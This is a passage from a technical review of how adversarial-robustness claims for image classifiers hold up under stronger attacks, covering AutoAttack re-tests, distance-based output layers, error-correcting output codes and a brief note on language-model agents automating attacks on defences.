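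| Curvature penalty (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | 83.11% | 41.4% | 38.50% |
| Linearity penalty (Qin and colleagues) | 86.28% | 52.81% | 52.84% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.82% | 66.9% | 26.93% |

The network of Qin and colleagues is the one exception among the 49. They had tested it with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. The last two networks would have set records if their reported figures had been right, but both were less robust than the 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues. Their high clean accuracy could have been a warning sign. Of the 25 networks that Croce and Hein tested at this budget, six had a clean accuracy above 90%, and AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of all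 six by at least 15 points.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. Three of its four attacks rely on gradients, so it can overestimate robustness, especially when a network's output jumps abruptly as the image changes. For this reason Croce and colleagues invite adaptive attacks on the networks in their RobustBench leaderboard, which ranks networks by accuracy under AutoAttack. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) proposes a distance-based output layer and warns that testing it with standard gradient attacks alone would give a false sense of security.

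### Checking the attack itself

One way to test whether an attack is strong enough is to plant an adversarial example and check whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues do this in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) by replacing the last layer of the defended network and leaving the rest unchanged. For each test image, they sample many points well inside the perturbation budget and at least one exactly at its limit. They train the new layer to put the points at the limit in one class and the other points, including the original image, in another. Each point at the limit is then a known adversarial example. They run the attack from the paper that proposed the defense on this modified network, and the attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of images. It should also do much better than random sampling with a similar number of tries,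 since otherwise the test was too easy.

The group applied this test to thirteen published defences whose original evaluations had been too weak, and eleven of the evaluations failed it. In one failed evaluation, the original attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of images. The code had let the network's normalisation layers change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and lengthened the attack from 20 steps to 75, it passed the test with a perfect score, and the robust accuracy of the real defence fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

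One of the two evaluations that wrongly passed used the network's own predictions in place of the true labels, so for some images that the network had misclassified, the attack corrected the mistake. The test could not detect this error because the rebuilt network never misclassifies the original image. In the other evaluation, the hidden examples were so easy to find that random sampling succeeded more than 75% of the time.

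An attack therefore has to pass the test, but passing doesn't prove that it is strong enough. If the attack fails, the defence may still be strong, but there is no longer a reason to believe the reported figure. The test has to be adapted for classifiers whose last layer isn't linear, such as those that compare distances to stored points.

### What adversarial training achieves

Adversarial training has held up much better than other defences. Mądry and colleagues' network had a robust accuracy of 44.04% under AutoAttack, only three points lower than in its original evaluation. A new architecture claimed to be naturally robust on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 should be compared with this figure and, if it also uses adversarial training, with the best adversarially trained networks.

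Those have improved a great deal. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 98 networks from 2018 to 2024 that RobustBench listed for this setting. Their average robust accuracy was 53.44%. The best network had a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%.

*MeanSparse* (2024) adds a step to a network that has already had adversarial training. The MeanSparse step comes before each activation function and removes small variations around a channel's average value. Its derivative is zero in the range where it removes them. This could mask gradients, so any gain from the step itself deserves more caution than the gain from adversarial training.

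Robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison reached 99.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 5.9 points more than the most robust network. He could compare 41 robust networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture, and the robust networks' clean accuracy was 7.9 points lower on average.

The most robust network's accuracy is 18 percentage points lower on attacked images than on clean ones, so AutoAttack makes it misclassify about one in five of the images it normally gets right. It is unclear how much of this gap larger networks could close. Croce and Hein observed in 2020 that larger networks were not necessarily more robust, and the network trained with extra unlabelled images was more robust than some much deeper ones.

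The right target for robust accuracy may also be lower than 100%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) studies how robustness grows with scale and includes an evaluation by people. Human judgements matter because a change of 8/255 could make a blurry cat look like a dog to people too, and the benchmark would then wrongly count a network's answer of "dog" as a mistake.

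### Re-testing by language models

Language-model agents have since begun to automate adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 can't be automated. In *AutoAdvExBench*, an agent receives a defence's paper and code and has to produce adversarial examples that defeat the defence. The benchmark has 51 implementations from research projects and 24 that Google researchers rewrote as teaching exercises.

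In the conference version of their paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and Sonnet 3.5 broke 13%. Language models have improved a lot since then, so these figures probably understate what current agents can do.

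A success in this benchmark doesn't settle whether a defence works, because the group sometimes simplified a defence or may have chosen poor settings for it. The group also found that most published defences are hard to re-test. Of 211 suitable papers with public code, they could get the code running for only 46. The rest usually failed because the code depended on outdated software or lacked instructions.

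## Radial basis units and other distance-based output layers

A radial basis function (RBF) unit stores a centre, and its response falls towards zero as the input moves away from that centre in any direction. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linearity and suggested that networks of RBF units resist them. Later designs put RBF units or class centres in the output layer, or spread them through the network. AutoAttack has since reduced the robust accuracy of three of these designs to 0.28% or less. A few small RBF classifiers have done better, and some of them have proofs of robustness.

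### Confidence far from the data

A linear output layer gives class $k$ the logit $w_k^\top x + b_k$. If an input keeps moving in a direction that favours class $k$, this logit grows without limit and the softmax probability approaches 1, even if no training image was ever nearby. An RBF unit with centre $\mu_k$ instead gives

$$p_k(x) = e^{-\beta\|x-\mu_k\|^2},$$

which is 1 at the centre and close to 0 far from it.

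Suppose the inputs are single numbers and two classes are centred at 1 and $-1$. A linear classifier with logits $2x$ and $-2x$ gives the first class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-4x})$. With $\beta = 1$, the RBF units output $e^{-(x-1)^2}$ and $e^{-(x+1)^2}$.

| Input $x$ | Linear classifier, first class | RBF unit, first class | RBF unit, second class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 37% | 37% |
| 1 | 98.2% | 100% | 1.8% |
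| 3 | 99.9994% | 1.8% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | almost exactly 100% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

Both classifiers choose the first class whenever $x$ is positive, so they never disagree about the answer. The same is true in any number of dimensions if each class has one centre and all the units have the same width, because the squared terms cancel when two distances are compared:

$$\|x-\mu_j\|^2 - \|x-\mu_k\|^2 = 2(\mu_k-\mu_j)^\top x + \|\mu_j\|^2 - \|\mu_k\|^2.$$

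The right-hand side is linear in $x$, so the boundary between two classes is flat. A softmax over the negative squared distances also gives the same probabilities as the linear classifier. In the example, the two squared distances differ by $4x$, so the result is again $1/(1+e^{-4x})$. A layer this simple therefore improves on a linear one only in its confidence, and only if no softmax follows the distances.

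### The original claim

Goodfellow and colleagues tested an RBF network with no hidden layers on MNIST digits altered by the gradient sign method at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. It misclassified 55.4% of them, but its average confidence was 1.2% on these mistakes, compared with 60.6% on clean test digits. Their maxout network was 97.6% confident in its mistakes. The researchers called RBF networks "naturally immune to adversarial examples, in the sense that they have low confidence" when fooled.

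The RBF network still got more than half the altered digits wrong, so this immunity concerns its confidence rather than its accuracy. Low confidence is useful if a system can decline to answer. On pure Gaussian noise, which has no correct answer, the RBF network never gave any digit a probability above 50%, whereas a linear softmax classifier did so 59.8% of the time. But the RBF network's confidence on clean digits averaged 60.6%, so many of them may also have had low confidence. The group didn't report how many clean digits a useful threshold would reject.

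The choice of attack also favoured the RBF network. If the loss is $-\log p_y$, then for an RBF unit it equals $\beta\|x-\mu_y\|^2$, and the attack raises it by moving $x$ away from the correct centre. This need not bring $x$ closer to any other centre, so the network will probably have low confidence. An attacker who knew that the system rejects uncertain inputs would instead try to raise the response of a wrong class, and the group reported no such attack.

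Goodfellow and colleagues did not expect shallow RBF networks to classify well, because a unit that responds only near one point misses shifted or slanted versions of the same digit. They therefore tried deeper networks with RBF and other quadratic units, but every model nonlinear enough to resist the perturbations had a high error rate even on its training images.

### Deep networks with an RBF output layer

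One way to avoid the training problem is to keep ordinary hidden layers and use RBF units only in the output layer. LeNet-5, a 1998 network for reading handwritten characters, used this design. Its output layer computed the squared distance between the image's features and a stored vector for each class, and the network predicted the class with the smallest distance. Each stored vector was a small black-and-white picture of a character, with pixels encoded as $+1$ or $-1$. Softmax layers later replaced this design because they are easier to train.

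Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, brought it back in a more general form. If $f(x)$ is the vector of features from the hidden layers, the distance to class $k$ is

$$d_k(x) = \|A_k^\top f(x) + b_k\|_p^p.$$

With $p = 2$, $A_k$ the identity matrix and $b_k = -\mu_k$, this is the squared distance to a centre $\mu_k$. Training can also adjust the matrix $A_k$, so that each class weights the features in its own way. The training loss for an image of class $y$, borrowed from methods that learn distances between examples, is

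$$d_y(x) + \sum_{j\neq y}\max\big(0,\ \lambda - d_j(x)\big).$$

The first term pulls the image towards its own class, and the others push it at least $\lambda$ away from every wrong class. With $\lambda = 10$, a correct distance of 2 and wrong distances of 15 and 7, the loss is $2 + 0 + 3 = 5$. Unlike in older RBF networks, the gradient doesn't vanish when an image is far from its centre.

The classifier rejects an image if every distance exceeds a threshold $T$. With a small convolutional network as $f$, the best version had 99.2% clean accuracy on MNIST without rejection, compared with 99.1% for the same network with a softmax layer. Habib Zadeh and colleagues then lowered $T$ until clean accuracy fell to 98% or 95%. At these thresholds, the classifier rejects about 1% and 4%, respectively, of the digits it would otherwise have classified correctly.

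They attacked the first 100 MNIST test images, trying each of the nine wrong digits as a target. The table gives the average number of targets reached per image and the root-mean-square change per pixel in the successful attacks with repeated steps.

| Network | Targets reached, one gradient sign step | Targets reached, repeated steps | Change per pixel, repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax output | 1.80 | 1.03 | 0.050 |
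| RBF output, 98% clean accuracy | 0.79 | 3.93 | 0.175 |
| RBF output, trained with noise, 98% | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.213 |
| RBF output, trained with noise, 95% | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.230 |

The results in the first row cast doubt on the attacks, and therefore on the apparently much greater robustness of the RBF network trained with noise. The softmax network had no defence, so a competent targeted attack should have reached all nine targets, but this one reached only about one. Habib Zadeh and colleagues ran the attacks with the default settings of Foolbox, a software package, and set no common perturbation budget, so the sizes of the changes vary as much as the success rates. When the RBF network was trained without noise, the attack that used repeated steps fooled it towards more targets than it did the softmax network, although the changes were larger.

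In the untargeted tests, most attacks on the RBF networks ended in rejection, and the group counted these as failed attacks, which is fair if rejection is harmless. However, the attacks were not designed to get past the rejection rule. They only lowered the score of the correct class, which again moves an image away from one centre without aiming at another.

The targeted L-BFGS attack comes closest to a real test, because it succeeds only if the network accepts the image as the chosen wrong digit. It often succeeded. The average change was 0.072 per pixel for the RBF network and 0.049 for the softmax network, or 0.116 and 0.075 when both had been trained with noise. The attack therefore had to change images about one and a half times as much to fool the RBF network. Habib Zadeh and colleagues argue that many of the altered digits had begun to look like their targets and could sometimes fool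 people too. This is plausible for the noise-trained RBF network, where the average change has an L2 length of about 3.2, the same as turning ten pixels from black to white.

Even these distances may be too large. Lowering the threshold from the 98% setting to the 95% setting only rules out changes that would have succeeded before, so the smallest successful change for each image can't get smaller. Yet the average distance fell from 0.072 to 0.063. Either the attack missed smaller changes at the 98% setting, or it failed on the harder images at the 95% setting and those images were left out of the average.

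### Units that respond to the largest difference

Luca de Alfaro, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, changed the hidden units as well as the output. His starting point was the dot-product argument, in which many small changes to the inputs of a linear unit add up. De Alfaro (2018), in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a unit that takes the largest of the differences instead of their sum:

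$$\exp\Big(-\max_i\big(u_i(x_i-w_i)\big)^2\Big).$$

Here $w$ is the centre, and each $u_i$ weights input $i$. At any point, only the input with the largest weighted difference from the centre affects the output. If an attacker changes every input by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, the unit's output changes by at most about $0.86\,\varepsilon\max_i u_i$, however many inputs it has.

Ordinary gradient descent trained these networks badly because the exponential is nearly flat far from the centre and the maximum passes a gradient to only one input. De Alfaro therefore trained with false derivatives, which he called pseudogradients. He replaced the true derivative of $e^{-z}$, which is $-e^{-z}$, with $-1/\sqrt{1+z}$. At $z = 9$, this increases the size of the derivative from about 0.0001 to about 0.32. He also let inputs close to the maximum share in the gradient. Training with pseudogradients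 raised the accuracy of a four-layer network on MNIST from 86.4% to 96.8%.

At a perturbation budget of 0.3, a ReLU network kept 1.98% accuracy after one gradient sign step and 0.06% after ten smaller steps, while the new network kept 94.90% and 93.27%. Under projected gradient descent with 100 steps and 20 restarts, the new network kept 93.32%, but the undefended ReLU network also kept 67.40%. This attack was not working properly, because it did much worse against the ReLU network than a single step did. The true gradient is also a poor guide for attacking the new units, for the same reasons that it is a poor guide for training them.

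*A New Family of Neural Networks Provably Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Agrawal, de Alfaro and Helmbold, 2019) addressed the second problem, masked gradients, by giving the attacker the pseudogradients too. The ten-step attack then reduced accuracy to 78.92% instead of 93.27%, so masked gradients accounted for at least 14 points of the earlier figure.

Agrawal and colleagues also obtained a lower bound on accuracy that doesn't depend on any attack. If a pixel has a value of 0.5 and the budget is 0.2, its altered value lies between 0.3 and 0.7. From such ranges one can calculate the lowest and highest possible response of each unit, layer by layer, through to the output. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no perturbation within the budget can change the answer. They used this method to prove that their network, after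 ordinary training on clean digits, keeps more than 80% accuracy on the MNIST test set at a budget of 0.2.

This is the strongest result for any of the RBF designs, and later attacks can't overturn it. Their further claim, that the units outperform adversarial training, has weaker support. They trained the ReLU networks on adversarial examples for only ten passes through the data, using the same ineffective kind of projected gradient descent. The convolutional MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept 88.50% accuracy under AutoAttack at the larger budget of 0.3, where the new network kept at most 78.92%. Croce and Hein also list a network trained for provable bounds, with a certified accuracy of 93.32% at 0.3.

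MNIST may suit these units unusually well. Its pixels are nearly all black or white, so a unit can distinguish ink from blank paper while responding little to small changes in pixel values. Neither paper tested colour photographs, where differences between classes are spread over many intermediate values. Other researchers later used infinity-norm distance neurons throughout a network to prove robustness bounds on harder images.

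### Fixed centres and separated prototypes

In the radial prediction layer of Herta and Voigt (2019), described in *Radial Prediction Layers*, the centres do not move during training. The network maps an image to a vector $o(x)$, and the probability of class $j$ is

$$\exp\big(-\beta\,\|o(x)-a\,e_j\|_2\big),$$

where $e_j$ has a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. Any two centres are $\sqrt2\,a$ apart. The probabilities need not sum to one, so an unfamiliar image can get a low probability for every class. Training only has to reduce the distance to the correct centre. On MNIST, clean accuracy was 98.80%, compared with 98.78% for softmax.

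Herta and Voigt tested robustness only with the gradient sign method on MNIST, where accuracy fell more slowly than with softmax. This is weak evidence of robustness to stronger attacks. The loss is the distance to the correct centre, so its gradient points away from that centre along whatever small error remains after training. For a well-fitted image, that direction has no particular connection with any other class. The group also trained ImageNet networks with this layer but reported no attacks on them.

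Taghanaki, Abhishek and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernelized Manifold Mapping to Diminish the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations*, added RBF units after each convolutional layer. For features $f$ at one position in the image, unit $k$ computes

$$\phi_k = \exp\big(-\beta_k\,(f-c_k)^\top\Psi^{-1}(f-c_k)\big).$$

The network learns the centre $c_k$, the width $\beta_k$ and the matrix $\Psi$, which lets the distance weight some directions more than others. It then appends weighted sums of the RBF responses to the original features and passes both on, so an attacker still has a path through the original features that bypasses the RBF units.

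On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, Taghanaki and colleagues' network kept 64.25% accuracy against the strongest attack they tried, a ten-step gradient attack with momentum. The same network without the RBF units kept 0.51%. They checked for gradient masking using the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues had published. Repeated steps lowered accuracy more than a single step, larger budgets lowered it more than smaller ones, and an attack that estimates gradients from random changes left it at 70.92%. They concluded that masking did not explain the robustness.

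The 98.79% accuracy that Taghanaki and colleagues measured against the Carlini and Wagner attack should also have raised doubts. That attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image, so it should eventually fool the network on almost every one. But they ran it for only 50 steps, far fewer than Carlini and Wagner had used. The attack with estimated gradients was also a weak check, because if the loss is nearly flat, the estimated gradients are close to zero too.

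Pang and colleagues (2020) and Mustafa and colleagues (2019) applied the same idea to CIFAR-10. Pang's group fixed one centre per class, with the centres as far apart as possible, and trained the network to map each image close to its class's centre. Mustafa's group trained the centres as well, and pushed the features of different classes into separate regions at several layers. Both groups hoped that with tighter, better-separated clusters, an attacker would have to move an image's features further to change its predicted class.

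Croce and Hein re-tested all three designs with AutoAttack. The budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Design | Images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, as reported | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF feature mapping (Taghanaki and colleagues) | MNIST | 98.86% | 64.25% | 0.00% |
| Fixed class centres (Pang and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 93.52% | 31.4% | 0.00% |
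| Separated prototypes (Mustafa and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 89.16% | 32.32% | 0.28% |
| Fixed class centres with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80.89% | 55.0% | 43.48% |
| Adversarial training alone (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |

In the re-test of the MNIST network, the attack that uses the cross-entropy loss left 30.50% accuracy, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 0.00%. So the loss was giving the gradient attacks unhelpful gradients, even though the network had appeared to pass the checks for gradient masking. The re-test didn't cover the chest X-rays and skin images that Taghanaki and colleagues had also used.

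With Pang's fixed centres, which were spaced apart to protect the network, accuracy was 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack, 0.00% under each of the two gradient attacks that don't use cross-entropy, and 35.82% under Square Attack. The scale of the distances is a likely cause of the high accuracy under the cross-entropy attack. If an image sits at its own class's centre and the other centres are 15 away, the correct class leads by 225 when squared distances serve as logits. With a lead that large, the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, as it does when someone scales up the logits.

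The weakness of Mustafa's network was easier to explain. The cross-entropy attack alone reduced its accuracy to 8.16%, so a more careful version of the usual test would have exposed most of the problem.

Adversarial training gave Pang's model real robustness, but no more than it gives by itself. The model's robust accuracy was 43.48%, slightly below that of the network of Mądry and colleagues, and its clean accuracy was 6 points lower. The two networks may differ in more than their output layers, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it gives no sign that the fixed centres helped. Pang's model would have looked more robust if tested only with the cross-entropy attack, which left it at 57.07% and Mądry's at 44.75%.

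### Why the last layer can't do it alone

An attacker changes pixels, and a distance-based output layer measures distances between features. Between the two are all the hidden layers. Suppose an image's features sit exactly at the centre of its class, and the nearest other centre is a distance $D$ away. The answer changes once the features have moved a little more than $D/2$ towards the other centre. If a small change to the image can move the features in that direction by up to $M$ times its own length, a perturbation of length

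$$\frac{D}{2M}$$

is about enough. With $D = 10$ and $M = 50$, that is 0.1, less than the change from turning one pixel from black to white.

Moving the centres apart increases $D$, but the network can meet the new targets by producing larger features. If the features and centres both double in scale, $D$ and $M$ also double, and every adversarial example works as before. Habib Zadeh and colleagues similarly observed that their margin $\lambda$ in theory changes only the scale of the distances, not the decisions. Resistance to adversarial examples depends on the ratio of $D$ to $M$, and the output layer does not control $M$. Training on clean images teaches the network to place those images near their centres but does not constrain where it places slightly altered copies.

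A rejection rule makes the attacker's task only somewhat harder. If the network accepts only features within a radius $r$ of a centre, the attacker has to move them by $D - r$ instead of $D/2$, which is less than twice as far. With $r = D/4$, it is 1.5 times as far. This rough calculation assumes that the features keep moving at the same rate, but it agrees with the L-BFGS results, in which the RBF layer with rejection also made the required change about 1.5 times as large.

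Adversarial training limits how far the features can move, which would explain why Pang's model became robust only with this training. The other way to control $M$ is to remove the hidden layers. If the RBF units compare the pixels directly with stored images, then $M = 1$, and an attacker has to change the picture by as much as the distances require. This makes the classifier more robust but less accurate, because it can't learn useful features.

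### A certified classifier on raw pixels

Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, worked out what such a shallow classifier can guarantee. It stores a set of components, which are learned images $w_k$, and measures how strongly each is present in an input:

$$s_k(x) = e^{-\|x-w_k\|/\sigma_k}.$$

The score of a class is a weighted average over the components. For each component, either its presence, $s_k$, or its absence, $1-s_k$, can count as evidence for the class. For instance, the absence of a horizontal bar could favour a 1 over a 7.

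The guarantee is easiest to see when classes use only presence. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ changes each distance $\|x-w_k\|$ by at most $\varepsilon$. It can therefore shrink or enlarge each $s_k$ by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the smallest of the widths. In the worst case the correct class's score $p_y$ shrinks by this factor while the best rival's score $p_c$ grows by it. The answer can't change as long as

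$$\varepsilon < \frac{\sigma}{2}\,\ln\frac{p_y}{p_c}.$$

With $\sigma = 2$ and scores of 0.6 and 0.1, the guaranteed distance is about 1.8. Saralajew and colleagues proved more general versions that also cover squared distances and evidence from absence. They then used the guaranteed distance as a training loss, so the classifier learns to increase it.

The tests used shallow classifiers on MNIST with an L2 perturbation budget of 1. GLVQ in the table is an older method that assigns an image to the class of its nearest learned prototype.

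| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 80.5% | 59.6% | 32.3% |
| Plain RBF network | 92.2% | 61.9% | none available |
| Component classifier, ordinary loss | 87.4% | 68.1% | 0.2% |
| Component classifier, robustness loss | 87.8% | 62.8% | 15.2% |
| Component classifier, flexible distance | 95.9% | 84.5% | 0.0% |

The true robust accuracy of the classifier trained for robustness lies between 15.2% and 62.8%. Saralajew and colleagues attribute the low certified accuracy to the proof, which repeatedly assumes the worst case for every distance at once. The new loss raised certified accuracy from 0.2% to 15.2% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by about 5 points, so it partly trained the classifier to suit the proof. GLVQ, a simpler method, still had twice the certified accuracy.

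The flexible distance in the last row measures how far an image is from a family of variations on a component rather than from a single picture. It gave the best clean accuracy and the best accuracy under attack, but no useful guarantee. All these shallow classifiers resisted AutoAttack fairly well, even those not trained for robustness, and Saralajew and colleagues say they don't know why. A plausible reason is that the classifiers have no hidden layers to magnify a perturbation. But the attack was allowed only small perturbations, and even the best of these classifiers makes several times as many mistakes on clean digits as an ordinary convolutional network.

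They also used the component classifier as the output layer of deep networks for photographs of birds, cars and pets, where it reached up to 93.9% clean accuracy. In these networks, the same proof applies only to changes in the features, so it gives no guarantee about changes in the pixels. The networks did not use RBF units, because the group could not train exponential units reliably on top of deep features. Goodfellow and colleagues had a similar problem with deep RBF networks ten years earlier.

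## Error-correcting output codes, generative classifiers and capsule networks

Error-correcting output codes represent each class by a string of bits instead of a class centre, so an attacker has to change many outputs at once. Generative classifiers and capsule networks compare a possible class with the input image.

### Classes as codewords

An error-correcting output code gives each class a string of bits, called its codeword, and trains a network to predict every bit. Here is a code for four classes:

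| Class | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Bit 5 | Bit 6 | Bit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ship | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Truck | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each bit encodes the answer to a yes-or-no question about the image, such as whether it shows an animal (bit 5). Any two codewords differ in four bits. Suppose the network outputs 1011111 for a picture of a cat. That string differs from the codeword for "cat" in one bit, from those for "dog" and "ship" in three, and from the one for "truck" in five, so the classifier picks the nearest codeword and labels the image "cat".

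If every two codewords differ in at least $d$ bits, this rule corrects up to $\lfloor (d-1)/2 \rfloor$ wrong bits, or one bit in this example. An attacker who flips the first three bits of the cat's codeword gets 0001111, which is one bit from "dog" and three from "cat". Ordinary labels have a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class, so any two labels differ in only two places.

Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, used codes of 16, 32 and 64 bits in which any two codewords differ in half the bits. They wrote the bits as $+1$ and $-1$, squeezed each raw output $z_i$ into that range with the tanh function, and gave class $k$ the probability

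$$p_k = \frac{\max(\tanh(z)\cdot C_k,\,0)}{\sum_j \max(\tanh(z)\cdot C_j,\,0)},$$

where $C_k$ is the codeword. They argued that changing one logit can be enough to fool a softmax layer, whereas an attacker against the code has to change many outputs in the right directions together. An attacker who changes too few of them should leave the classifier uncertain.

With a 16-bit code, two codewords differ in eight bits, and the attacker has to flip five of those eight. This makes the attack modestly harder at best. Suppose that flipping any one bit takes a perturbation of length $r$. If the directions that flip different bits are perpendicular, flipping five takes $r\sqrt5$, or about $2.2r$. If one direction flips all five, it still takes only $r$, and the code gives no benefit.

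Verma and Swami noted that correlated errors reduce the effective distance between codewords, so they divided the bits among four separate networks. Under a projected gradient descent attack on CIFAR-10, a single network with a 16-bit code had 9.9% accuracy, and the four-network version had 51.5%. Longer codes reached 57.4% and 60.1%, compared with 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

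### Re-testing the codes

On MNIST, Verma and Swami's classifier kept nearly 40% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every digit into the same grey square. This should have been a warning, but they took the drop in accuracy around this budget as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues saw the result as a sign that gradients were being masked.

Tramèr and colleagues traced the gradient masking to the code that computes the probabilities. It applied an S-shaped function, then a logarithm, then a softmax, and the attack's loss took a second logarithm, which made the gradients numerically unstable. They removed the S-shaped function and the first logarithm and switched to a loss based on the margin between classes. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.031, this reduced accuracy to below 20%. When they targeted each of the nine wrong classes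 from five random starting points, accuracy fell below 5%, compared with the reported 57%.

Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, set themselves the harder task of reaching a chosen class. If that class has the codeword $t_1, \dots, t_N$, their attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2 - \lambda \min\big(\min_i 2t_i z_i(x+\delta),\; c\big).$$

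The inner minimum selects the bit that agrees least with the target codeword, so the attack improves whichever bit is worst until all of them agree by a margin set by $c$. With no fixed limit on the perturbation, the attack reached the target for 98.6% of CIFAR-10 images, 93.3% of traffic signs and 72.3% of MNIST digits.

The code had helped little, since it made the attacker change the image by only about a fifth more. The average distortion that Zhang and colleagues report corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 3.1 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.6 for an ordinary network under the Carlini and Wagner attack.

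With a larger margin $c$, the network was also confident in its wrong answers. It gave the wrong class an average probability of 99.3%, higher than the 90.8% it gave the correct class on clean images. The changes to the images were still only about 4.3 levels.

### One network per bit

Researchers later tried to make the bits more independent. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) uses a code whose yes-or-no questions differ as much as possible, because similar questions would let an attack on one bit carry over to the others. But the bits share the lower layers of one network, so they rely on common low-level features that an attacker can exploit.

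Philippon and Gagné (2023) measured the effect of this sharing in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*. They trained 16-bit classifiers on CIFAR-10 and attacked 2,000 test images with perturbations of up to 0.031, using several versions of projected gradient descent adapted to the code. The table gives the accuracy under the most successful version.

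| Design | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Four bits share most layers | 88.5% | 1.4% |
| Two bits share most layers | 87.5% | 7.1% |
| One network per bit | 85.8% | 26.4% |
| One network per bit, each with its own adversarial training | 80.7% | 41.6% |

An ordinary ensemble of 16 networks, all trained on the full ten-class task, had almost no robust accuracy, so voting among separate networks can't explain the 26.4%. Philippon and Gagné also found that when bits shared layers, attacks most often flipped eight of them, the full distance to another codeword. With separate networks, attacks more often flipped only about as many bits as needed.

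The 26.4% may still be too high. The attack left 41.1% accuracy when it kept only its final image, but 26.4% when it could keep any successful image along the way. It was apparently stepping into and out of misclassified regions, which suggests that its steps were too large for it to converge. Philippon and Gagné used no gradient-free attack, though they confirmed that accuracy falls to about zero at a budget of 0.08. Even if the reported accuracies are right, the adversarially trained version is no better than the network of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack and had higher clean accuracy.

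Training a separate network for each bit doesn't make the bits' errors independent. In *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*, Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023) trained 16 networks for MNIST, one per bit, with codewords at least eight bits apart. Their classifier can correct up to three bits and rejects any image whose bits are too far from every codeword. They tested it on adversarial examples made against an ordinary ten-class network with a perturbation budget of 0.3. With correction switched off, the classifier accepts an image only if all 16 bits match a codeword, yet 43.5% of the altered digits matched the codeword of a wrong class. The perturbations had flipped at least eight bits to produce these matches, even though they were computed without any knowledge of the code.

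At a budget of 0.1, the code with three-bit correction classified 93.4% of these transferred images correctly and 4.1% wrongly, compared with 84.3% and 15.7% for an ordinary ensemble of the same size. But correction enlarges the set of strings that the classifier accepts, so it accepted 32.86% of pure noise images as digits with three-bit correction, compared with 0.12% without correction.

Codewords can also be learned from the images. In *Contrastive ECOC*, Chou and Chen (2025) did this with losses that push the classes' codewords apart and make the bits less correlated. Their best version had 14.51% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under projected gradient descent, compared with 0% for an ordinary network. Another version's accuracy fell from 40.77% under a single gradient step to 3.21% under repeated steps. They did not test an attack designed for the code or combine the code with adversarial training,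 so their results give little reason to expect learned codes to resist attacks better than random ones.

### Modelling the image instead of the boundary

An ordinary classifier learns which class is likely given an image. A generative classifier learns what images of each class look like, and then chooses the class that best accounts for the image in front of it. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(x \mid y)\,p(y).$$

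Suppose 3s and 7s are equally common. If the model of 3s gives an image a log-probability of $-200$ and the model of 7s gives it $-230$, the classifier labels the image a 3. An image that neither model accounts for gets a low log-probability from both, so the classifier can also reject it.

The first test of this idea on adversarial examples, in 2014, used a deep Boltzmann machine, a network that learns the joint distribution of images and labels. Its error rate on MNIST digits rose from 0.88% on clean images to 97.5% after one gradient sign step at a budget of 0.25. Generative training is therefore not enough by itself to make a classifier resistant, though other kinds of generative model might do better.

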